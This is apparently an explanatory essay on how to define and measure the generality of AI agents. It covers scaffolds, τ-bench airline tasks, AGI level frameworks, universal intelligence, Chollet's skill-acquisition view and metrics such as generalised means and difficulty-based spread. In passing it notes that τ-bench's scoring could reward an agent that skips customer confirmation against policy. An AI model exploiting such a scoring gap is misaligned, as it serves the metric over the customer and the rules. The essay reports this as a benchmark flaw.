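# Measuring How General an AI Agent Is

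## What is a general AI agent, and how does it differ from a tailored one?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by acting on its surroundings in several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most are tailored agents, which developers have prepared in advance for one kind of work, such as answering an airline's customers or fixing bugs in a company's code. A general agent does not need such preparation. The same system should be able to do both jobs unchanged, even though they involve different tools and rules.

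The core of an agent is its model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Today this is almost always a large language model. A model alone cannot open a booking or edit a file, so it needs a scaffold, the layer of prompts, tools, memory and control logic around it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the scaffold determines what input the model gets, which tools it may call and when it may stop. The central part of the scaffold is a loop. A system without a loop answers once and stops, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes it as a text generator.

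Engineers often call a scaffold a "harness", and *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popular formula "agent = model + harness" to articles Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026. But a test harness is the software that runs agents on a set of tasks and records the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together.

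### One task, from request to result

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A written policy states what the airline allows, a set of functions lets the agent read or change the database, and a second language model plays the customer. Together, these make up the agent's setting, which is the environment it works in, including its tools, rules and constraints.

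Suppose a customer wants to fly two days later than booked. The scaffold combines her message with the airline's policy and descriptions of the available functions, and sends it all to the model. The model outputs a request for her user ID, which the scaffold sends to her. She provides the ID but doesn't remember her reservation number. The model then outputs a call to the function get_user_details with her ID. The scaffold passes the call to the airline's software, which returns a profile with her reservation numbers. The scaffold adds the profile to the running record that the model receives on its next turn.

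A second call, get_reservation_details, shows an economy ticket. The airline's policy, printed in full in the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows them on other tickets if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The airline's software does not check this rule, so the agent has to check it before acting. The agent then searches for flights on the new date, gives the customer the details and price, and waits for an explicit yes and a payment method before calling update_reservation_flights, which changes the database.

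Yao and colleagues write each pass through the loop as (s, a) → (s′, o), where an action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and an observation o, the part of the result the agent sees. The transition is deterministic when the action is a function call, but not when it is a message to the customer, because a language model writes the reply. The same request can therefore lead to a different conversation on each run.

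A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in one or more settings, with a rule for scoring them. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, and the agent's reward on each is r = r_action × r_output. The term r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed. Each term is otherwise 0, so an agent that says it changed a flight but didn't gets no reward.

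The scoring rule is separate from the setting, and the two can conflict. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by never getting the customer's confirmation and still score 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem in late 2025. The answer key called for refusing a customer with a basic economy ticket, but the model upgraded the cabin, which the policy permits, and then changed the flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that this counted as a failure. Some tasks are also faulty. The benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known errors in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks, and the maintainers issued corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

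### What tailoring consists of

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, divides an agent into its model, the scaffolding that stays the same in every setting (such as access to files and a command line), and the scaffolding made for one family of settings. Tailoring an agent means adding setting-specific scaffolding or training the model for the setting. Material that the setting gives every agent, such as an airline's policy and function list, does not count as tailoring, but advice that a developer wrote after studying airline tasks does.

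Such advice is the most common form of tailoring. For example, the prompt for τ-bench's reference agent instructs the model to act as a customer service agent, to either send a message or call a tool on each turn, but not both, and to produce valid JSON, a structured text format. *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, points out that these instructions mix facts about the task with assumptions about one agent design.

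Instructions of this kind can raise an agent's score considerably. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, a place to write out reasoning between actions, and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. The share of airline tasks it solved in a single attempt rose from 37% to 57%. The tool helped less without the prompt, so much of the gain came from the airline-specific text. Developers' published scores may include such help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the published airline results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 came from runs with extra instructions appended to the airline's policy.

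A developer can also fix the tool list in advance. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen functions for the airline, including cancel_reservation and search_onestop_flight. An agent that will only serve this airline needs no other tools, so its developer can leave out the web browser and the file editor.

Hard-coded steps go further, because they take decisions away from the model. A few lines of ordinary code could block every flight change on a basic economy ticket, so enforcing that rule would no longer depend on the model. Rodionov measured the effect of such a change on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The game's description already included instructions on when to restart after losing. Moving that decision into a script raised the mean score of an agent running GPT-5.5 at high effort from 34.9% to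 45.9%. The token-based cost also nearly tripled, so extra computation may account for part of the gain.

Some developers put worked examples into the prompt, and sometimes these come from the test itself. The resulting scores don't show how well the agent does even the one job it was tailored for. *TAU-bench Airline*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, announced in December 2025 that its maintainers had removed all results for one scaffold because the scaffold's file of demonstrations contained tasks from the test set.

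Training is the hardest kind of tailoring to see from outside. Barres and colleagues describe APIGen-MT, a project whose developers drew up sequences of dependent tool calls, simulated conversations around them, and used the conversations to train agents for τ-bench. The scaffold of such an agent may not mention airlines, because the tailoring is in the model's weights.

Apart from the leaked examples, none of this is cheating. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) orders scaffolds from an open instruction, through a broad prompt and lists of skills, to a scripted pipeline. An open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavy scaffold tests whether it can execute and adapt one. Both are useful to know, but an agent's score with one is a poor guide to its performance with the other.

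### The same agent in a code repository

If the airline agent were moved to a software project, only its model would still be useful. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known software benchmark, takes reported faults from popular Python projects and scores a repair by running the project's tests. The repair must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. None of the fourteen airline functions can open a file, and the prompt describes a customer service job. There is also no customer to supply a user ID or say yes, so a script that begins by asking for the ID would never get past its first step.

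With the rest stripped out, the same model runs in a plain loop with a command line and access to the files. It receives the fault report and the repository. It has to find out how the project is organised, locate the fault, edit the code, run the tests and recognise when the work is finished. The cycle of action and result is the same as in the airline example, but nobody has written down the procedure.

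In practice, it is hard to remove all preparation. SWE-bench has no standard instructions for making a repair or formatting the submission, so every user writes some. As a result, according to ICLR Blogposts, different agents work under different conditions.

A general agent can also lose points on a benchmark designed around one scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks under a scaffold written for τ-bench and under a general one. τ-bench computes a reward only when an episode formally ends, and the general scaffold often stopped without triggering this ending. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that only about half of the general scaffold's episodes were graded, while the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high setting, scored 56% with the tailored scaffold and 18% in its other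 leaderboard entry. The missing grades probably explain some of that gap.

### A working definition

*The Open Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of agents across six benchmarks, describes a more general agent as "one you can drop into a new setting and have it just work". The ICLR Blogposts essay similarly describes a general agent as one that operates effectively in unfamiliar environments and solves tasks there "without environment-specific manual tuning".

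Both definitions require that nobody adapts the agent and that it succeeds. An agent can easily meet one condition without the other, and Rodionov uses "environment-agnostic" only to mean that an agent's code, prompts and starting tools stay unchanged, not that it will do well. The ban on adapting applies only to the developer, so the agent may write notes or build its own helper programs once a task has begun. It is less clear how long the agent may take to learn a new setting. In the ICLR essay, a general agent should absorb a setting's knowledge and refine its behaviour through interaction, whereas "just work" suggests that it should succeed more or less from the start. A test that allows practice could rank the same agents differently from one that forbids it.

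It also helps to separate a general agent from a general model and a general scaffold, since people often use the words interchangeably.

A general model can handle many kinds of text request. Inside the airline scaffold, it is still part of a tailored agent, and the agent's behaviour can't be safely inferred from the model's. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues this for safety tests, because a model inside a scaffold receives far longer and more complex inputs than a model answering questions. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary.

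A general scaffold contains nothing specific to one setting. It can be very small. One that alternates reasoning with tool calls has 358 lines of code, according to the ICLR essay. But the model it runs limits how well it performs. In Rodionov's experiments of September and October 2026, the same scaffold scored 27.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 89.6% with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort.

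A general agent is a combination of model and scaffold that succeeds across settings without being changed for each one. Rodionov's slightly revised version, again with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, comes reasonably close to this over a narrow range of settings: it scored 91.0% on the puzzle games, 71.9% on a set of mazes and 85.4% on Terminal-Bench, a suite of practical command-line tasks. The three scores use different scales, so they do not show where the agent is strongest. A scaffold tailored to the puzzle games reached 97.9% on them with the same model, at nearly one and a half times the token-based cost. The tailored scaffold added only a prescribed way of organising the work, with no extra rules or solutions, and the general agent had the information and tools to devise that organisation itself.

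Three settings are few, so measuring generality has to begin with how wide a range of settings an agent works in. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* treats generality as a spectrum, which makes the answer a matter of degree. Measurement also has to cover how well the agent performs across that range and whether it stays capable as the range grows. An agent that accepts both flight changes and code repairs but finishes few of either is broad but not very capable. Cost matters too, and the paper holds that a system able to handle everything at ruinous expense is not general in any way that matters. Even if such a system is considered general but uneconomic, a company choosing between it and two cheap tailored agents would need to know its cost.

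## In what sense does generality come in degrees?

The simplest way to describe an AI system's breadth is to call it either narrow or general. A chess program is narrow, and a chatbot that answers questions on almost anything is general. An agent that can change flights, book hotels and repair software but do little else fits neither label as neatly.

### Many grades of performance, two of breadth

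In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) from Google DeepMind propose an influential framework of this kind called "Levels of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The framework grades systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

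Morris and colleagues grade performance more finely than breadth. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Breadth has only two grades. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging but general.

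A range of tasks can grow gradually, so the framework's definition of generality would allow many grades, but its two columns don't show them. At the competent level, the narrow column contains both voice assistants such as Siri and the leading language models of 2023, which appear there for the subset of tasks they did well, such as short essays and simple code. The framework doesn't record which of two narrow systems is broader.

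The boundary between the columns is also unclear. A general system must reach its performance level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people don't perform equally well on all tasks either. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that could guide the choice of tasks, and concludes that existing benchmarks do not cover all of human cognition.

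### Five levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accept this work as a starting point but object to the two classes. They argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that anyone forecasting an agent's effects needs to know the degree. A highly specialised agent can cause serious problems in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt several sectors at once, whereas a general agent might.

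Their scale starts at G.0, for a system that cannot do any task, and has five levels above that. They define the levels in words and don't specify tests, but each definition implies what kind of evidence would show that an agent had reached that level.

| Level | Definition | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|---|
| G.1, single speciality | Masters one task but cannot transfer the ability even to closely related ones | Strong results on the task, and failure on slight variations of it |
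| G.2, task domain mastery | Masters a set of related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Strong results across the set, and failure outside it |
| G.3, multiple task domains | Succeeds in domains that need different cognitive abilities | Success by the same agent in at least two unlike domains |
| G.4, majority of task domains | Succeeds in most human cognitive domains | An agreed list of domains, and success in more than half |
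| G.5, fully general | Does all human cognitive tasks in all domains | Success throughout the list, and no failures in a determined search for them |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place four systems on the scale. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is at G.1. Waymo's self-driving car is at G.2, because driving and navigation involve several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at G.3. By the same reasoning, an agent that books, changes and cancels flights belongs at G.2, and Rodionov's agent, which did well at puzzle games, mazes and command-line work, could reasonably be placed at G.3.

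Higher levels of generality are harder to establish. A benchmark can show success in two dissimilar domains, but G.4 requires a count of all domains. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), there is no canonical distribution of human tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities, and human competence itself reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. No finite test could establish G.5, although one ordinary task the agent cannot do would rule it out.

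The scale is also coarse in the middle, where most of the interesting comparisons between today's agents fall. G.3 covers everything from two domains to almost half of them. ChatGPT-3.5 is at the same level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though ChatGPT-3.5 could only write replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer. The standard of success also drops from mastery at G.1 and G.2 to successful operation at the higher levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that measurement needs more work, and they suggest possible metrics for an agent's influence on its environment and the complexity of its goals, but none for generality.

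### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every environment that a computer could simulate, so they don't have to choose a list of tasks. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The rewards define the goal, so each environment is both a setting and a task. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of past results can do better if they are heavily biased.

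Legg and Hutter write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and they cap this total at 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of μ on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

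Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. Their weights reward agents that, on average, reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Complexity is also different from difficulty. For example, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

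The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would lose badly at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

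Υ is a continuous scale, so it allows any number of degrees. But it combines capability and generality in one number. An agent can raise its score either by doing better in simple environments it already handles or by coping with new ones, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Nobody can compute the sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether some of those will ever stop running. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition, not a test. For a test, they suggest sampling environments at random and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to develop a usable version. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), sampling is difficult because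 most environments do not separate good agents from bad ones. Every agent gets the same score or gets stuck after a few steps.

### The choice of reference machine

A less obvious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

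Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that without such restrictions the effect can be extreme. They consider an environment in which a first action of α brings the maximum reward forever and a first action of β brings none. They choose weights that give this environment 0.999 of the total and leave 0.001 for all the others. Any agent that begins with α scores above 0.999, and any agent that begins with β scores below 0.001, no matter what else either can do.

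The same method undermines AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

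These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but there is no definition of a natural one. Requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one is not enough because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, somebody would still have to choose the standard. Υ therefore makes precise what it means for one agent to be more general than another given a set of weights, but it does not supply weights that everyone has reason to accept.

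### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Universal intelligence depends only on results. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked in a wide enough range of environments. Chollet (2019) disagrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, and that the resulting score hides how well the system itself can generalise. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, which is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Similarly, an airline's AI agent may be able to change a flight only because its developer wrote out the procedure.

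Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition takes account of the scope of tasks, the system's priors (what it has built in from the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to new tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) summarises this measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. The paper concludes that general intelligence, defined this way, is a scale.

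Suppose three agents each complete 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar booking system. The first needed five practice tasks, the second needed 500, and the third needed none because its developer had put the procedure in the prompt. A test of skill ranks them equally. Chollet's measure ranks the first agent above the second, and it counts the procedure against the third as prior knowledge.

In practice it is hard to know how much prior knowledge and experience to count against a system. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of it concerned the task. Chollet responded by designing a benchmark, ARC, around an explicit set of priors close to those humans are born with. ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark in the same series.

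Another objection is that learning speed may be only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises this doubt, while accepting that learning speed is one manifestation of intelligence. How much learning speed matters depends on the agent's work. A company with one stable booking system may not care how its agent acquired its skill, but a company that replaces its software every few months has good reason to care.

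### Can one scale rank every agent?

Chollet's measure still needs a scope of tasks, just as Legg and Hutter's needs weights on environments. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997) shows why such a choice is unavoidable. Averaged over all possible optimisation problems, every algorithm performs equally well. As *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, an algorithm that beats another on one set of problems must do worse on all the rest.

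Suppose each of two closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, so there are four possible arrangements. One agent always opens the left box first, and another always opens the right box first. Each finds a prize on its first try in two of the four arrangements, so they do equally well if all four are equally likely, but the first agent does better when prizes are more common on the left.

Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, and they do not weight them equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all algorithms tie on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values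 of a problem's candidate solutions always produces another problem in the set. In such a set, finding a good solution does not help an algorithm find a better one. Igel and Toussaint argue that problems of practical interest are unlikely to form such a set.

Equal weighting is also a strange assumption about the world. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), it puts nearly all the weight on functions that are almost random. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the example of ravens. Nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is equally likely to be any colour. In a world with regularities, some agents can be better than others across a wide range of tasks. The theorem means that an agent's advantage always depends on which problems are included and how much weight each gets, but it does not rule out general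 agents.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that involves no averaging, so it holds however tasks are weighted. Every agent that learns patterns in streams of binary data fails at some learnable task at which another such agent succeeds. Generality in this sense therefore has no maximum. An agent could still do every task people do, since those are only some of the learnable tasks.

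Changing the weights can also reverse a comparison between two useful agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. The same can happen with more ordinary systems, as in the invented figures below.

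| | Airline tasks | Code repairs | Average, equal weights | Average, 20% airline and 80% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 55% | 52% |

Agent A leads when the two kinds of task count equally, but Agent B leads when code repairs make up four-fifths of the work. They tie when airline tasks have 40% of the weight. An airline and a software company could therefore rank the agents in opposite orders and both be right. Whatever the weights, B performs more evenly, since its success rates in the two settings differ by 10 percentage points and A's differ by 60.

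### What "more general" can mean

One meaning of greater generality is wider coverage. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes that one agent is more generalisable than another if the region of tasks it covers contains the other's. This comparison needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked because each covers something the other does not. It also needs a threshold for success. If an agent must complete at least half the tasks in a setting to cover it, B covers both settings and A covers only the airline. If the threshold is 70%, A still covers the airline, but B covers neither setting.

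Coverage also needs a limited list of settings, because if the list includes every computable environment, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing, for any two agents that act differently, an environment that leads both to the point where their actions diverge, then rewards one choice forever and gives nothing for the other.

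In a second sense, one agent is more general than another if it has a higher weighted average score across tasks. This average can compare any two agents, but someone has to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, and a company might weight each kind of task by its share of the company's workload. Measures computed from benchmark scores also require a choice of weights, even if they count every benchmark equally. An average can also hide uneven performance, as A's 60% does. But evenness alone is not enough, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly even.

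"More general" can also mean faster to adapt. Suppose A and B both enter a third setting that neither has seen. A completes 20% of tasks at first and 70% after ten rounds of practice, while B completes 40% throughout. B does better at first, so it would win by the Open Agent Leaderboard's "just work" standard, but A does better after practice. Anyone comparing them therefore has to state how much practice is allowed and what each agent knew beforehand.

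## How can scores on many tasks be turned into a measure of generality?

Most comparisons of agents report an average. Suppose one agent completes 60% of the tasks in each of four settings, while another completes every task in two settings, 40% in the third and none in the fourth. Both average 60%, even though the second agent fails every task in one setting. Several simple statistics distinguish the two agents.

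| | Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Scores of 1, 1, 0.4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.42 |
| Worst score | 0.60 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. The second agent's scores differ from 0.6 by 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The squares of these differences average 0.18, which is the variance, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.42. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* defines generalisability as "consistently high performance" and calls for metrics based on variance. But variance measures only consistency, and it can rise when an agent improves. If the first agent learned to complete every task in the fourth setting, its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 0.17.

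The worst score never falls when an agent improves, but it ignores every setting except one. Chance also tends to push it below the agent's true success rate. Suppose that rate is 60% in all four settings and each setting has only ten tasks. The worst observed score will average about 44%, because it comes from whichever setting had the worst luck. Adding more settings of the same size lowers that average further.

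The geometric mean is a compromise. It multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root, so every score affects the result, and low scores affect it most. Doubling any one score raises the result by 19%, so an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. However, a single score of zero makes the result zero.

### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

These averages belong to one family, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is:

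((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati computes the mean for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. On this measure, the even agent in the table still gets 60%, while the uneven one gets about 19%.

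Fourati argues that a measure of generality should be strict because general intelligence depends on several abilities working together. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what has been learned, so excelling in one area can't make up for a missing ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues rated GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities. GPT-4 (2023) averaged 27% and GPT-5 (2025) averaged 58%. Fourati's measure lowers these scores to 7% and 24%.

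Much of GPT-5's fall comes from a single zero, for storing long-term memories. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of a full score, so that one zero doesn't reduce the whole result to zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The same scores would give 0% without a floor and about 39% with a floor of 1%. When Fourati raises the memory score to 30% and leaves the other nine unchanged, the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%, while the strict measure rises from 24% to about 55%.

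Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and Fourati points out that 24% is closer to these results than 58% is. This is weak support, since there's no reason the percentage of puzzles solved should be on the same scale as an average of scores for ten abilities.

The strict measures, which let one weakness pull down the whole score, make more sense for abilities that tasks use together than for separate jobs. If most jobs need memory, an agent without it will struggle with nearly all of them, and an ordinary average is misleading. But an agent that can't change a flight may still repair code well, and a company that wants both jobs done could send the flight changes to another system.

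The choice of average can change which system ranks first. Fourati also gathers the published scores of four models from late 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% against 42.3%). The reversal is due to one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests understanding of computer screens. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on both averages.

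### Sorting tasks by difficulty

All these statistics also depend on how the tester groups the tasks. Suppose an agent completes every flight change and no cancellations, and there are equal numbers of each. The agent scores 50% if the tester treats the airline as one setting, but 100% and 0% if the tester counts changes and cancellations separately, which makes its performance look much less even. Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem, because even an excellent all-round agent does worse in a hard setting than in an easy one.

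Another approach ignores the groups and orders the tasks by difficulty. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021). On this view, a perfectly general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. An agent that solves some very hard tasks but fails easy ones is a specialist.

The paper that proposes the measure compares two invented agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. By the proposed measure, the second agent is more general, even though its scores vary more across tasks (a variance of 0.203, against 0.016 for the first). The measure is based on how reliably an agent answers questions at each level of difficulty, and each task contains questions at several levels. The second agent is reliable on easy questions, and its success drops sharply beyond a certain difficulty. The first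 is unreliable at every level because it always fails questions on one subject.

To turn this into a formula, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. An agent's capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. So does any other agent whose curve covers the same area, wherever its successes lie. A second integral records where they lie, by multiplying each success by its difficulty:

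M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent's successes are all on the easiest tasks. The agent then solves everything from difficulty 0 to Ψ, and M equals Ψ²/2. Any other pattern has a larger M. The measure's designers define spread, S, as the square root of twice the excess:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

The square root puts S in the same units as difficulty. Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite when the spread is zero.

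The table compares three agents on tasks spread uniformly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Each solves half of them.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves only the easier half | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the harder half | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the second agent, ψ is 0.5 throughout, so M is 25, half the integral of h from 0 to 10. Then 2M − Ψ² = 50 − 25 = 25, and S is 5. For the third, M is 37.5, the integral of h from 5 to 10, so S = √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.07. A normalised version of the measure avoids infinite values and gives the three agents +1, 0 and −1.

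The agents have the same average score, but the first agent's failures are more predictable. Its capability and a task's difficulty are enough to determine whether it will succeed. When two agents both have zero spread, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

The designers also argue that a general pattern makes good use of limited resources. If all tasks are equally common and equally rewarded, and easy ones take less effort, an agent gains most by covering the easy ones first. The rewards may not be equal for commercial agents, since a company might pay far more for one difficult repair than for a hundred simple ones.

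The formula does not measure how much an agent can do. An agent has zero spread whether it solves all the tasks, none of them, or only the easiest tenth. Generality in this sense therefore has to be reported alongside capability. The two numbers separate what Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence combines in a single score.

A more serious limitation is that very different agents can have the same curve. Suppose half the tasks at each difficulty involve an airline and half involve code. An agent that does all the airline tasks and none of the code tasks has a spread of 5, and so does an agent that succeeds at random half the time on both. A buyer would need the separate airline and code scores to tell the reliable specialist from the unreliable all-rounder.

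### Mazes, letter series and the choice of scale

The measure's designers tried it on several tests, mostly to see whether capability and generality vary independently. In one, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, choosing a route through each to collect as many dots as possible. The designers estimated each maze's difficulty from features such as its size and the number of steps. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of people had a negative value, meaning they did relatively better on the harder mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so a person's capability was almost no help in predicting their generality.

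With only 23 mazes each, some of the negative values could be due to luck or lapses of attention. People can also have strategies that happen to suit particular mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

Another test asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to complete series of letters. The measure of difficulty was a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts how long the shortest program takes to run. The people's generality averaged 0.45, and the more capable people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36). Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that followed such progressions but failed simple ones that didn't, a specialisation that an average score would not show.

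Both results depend on how far apart the difficulty scale places tasks, as well as on their order. Suppose agent P reliably completes tasks that take a person up to 2 minutes, succeeds half the time on tasks of 2 to 8 minutes, and fails at anything longer. Agent Q is reliable up to 60 minutes, succeeds half the time between 60 and 120, and fails beyond that. For curves of this shape, the spread is half the width of the unreliable band. Measured in minutes, the bands are 6 and 60 wide, so P is more general, with a spread of 3 compared with 30 for Q.

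But it may be more natural to measure difficulty in doublings of time. Going from 2 minutes to 8 takes two doublings, while going from 60 to 120 takes one. P's spread is now 1 and Q's is 0.5, so Q is more general, even though the tasks, their order and the agents' results haven't changed.

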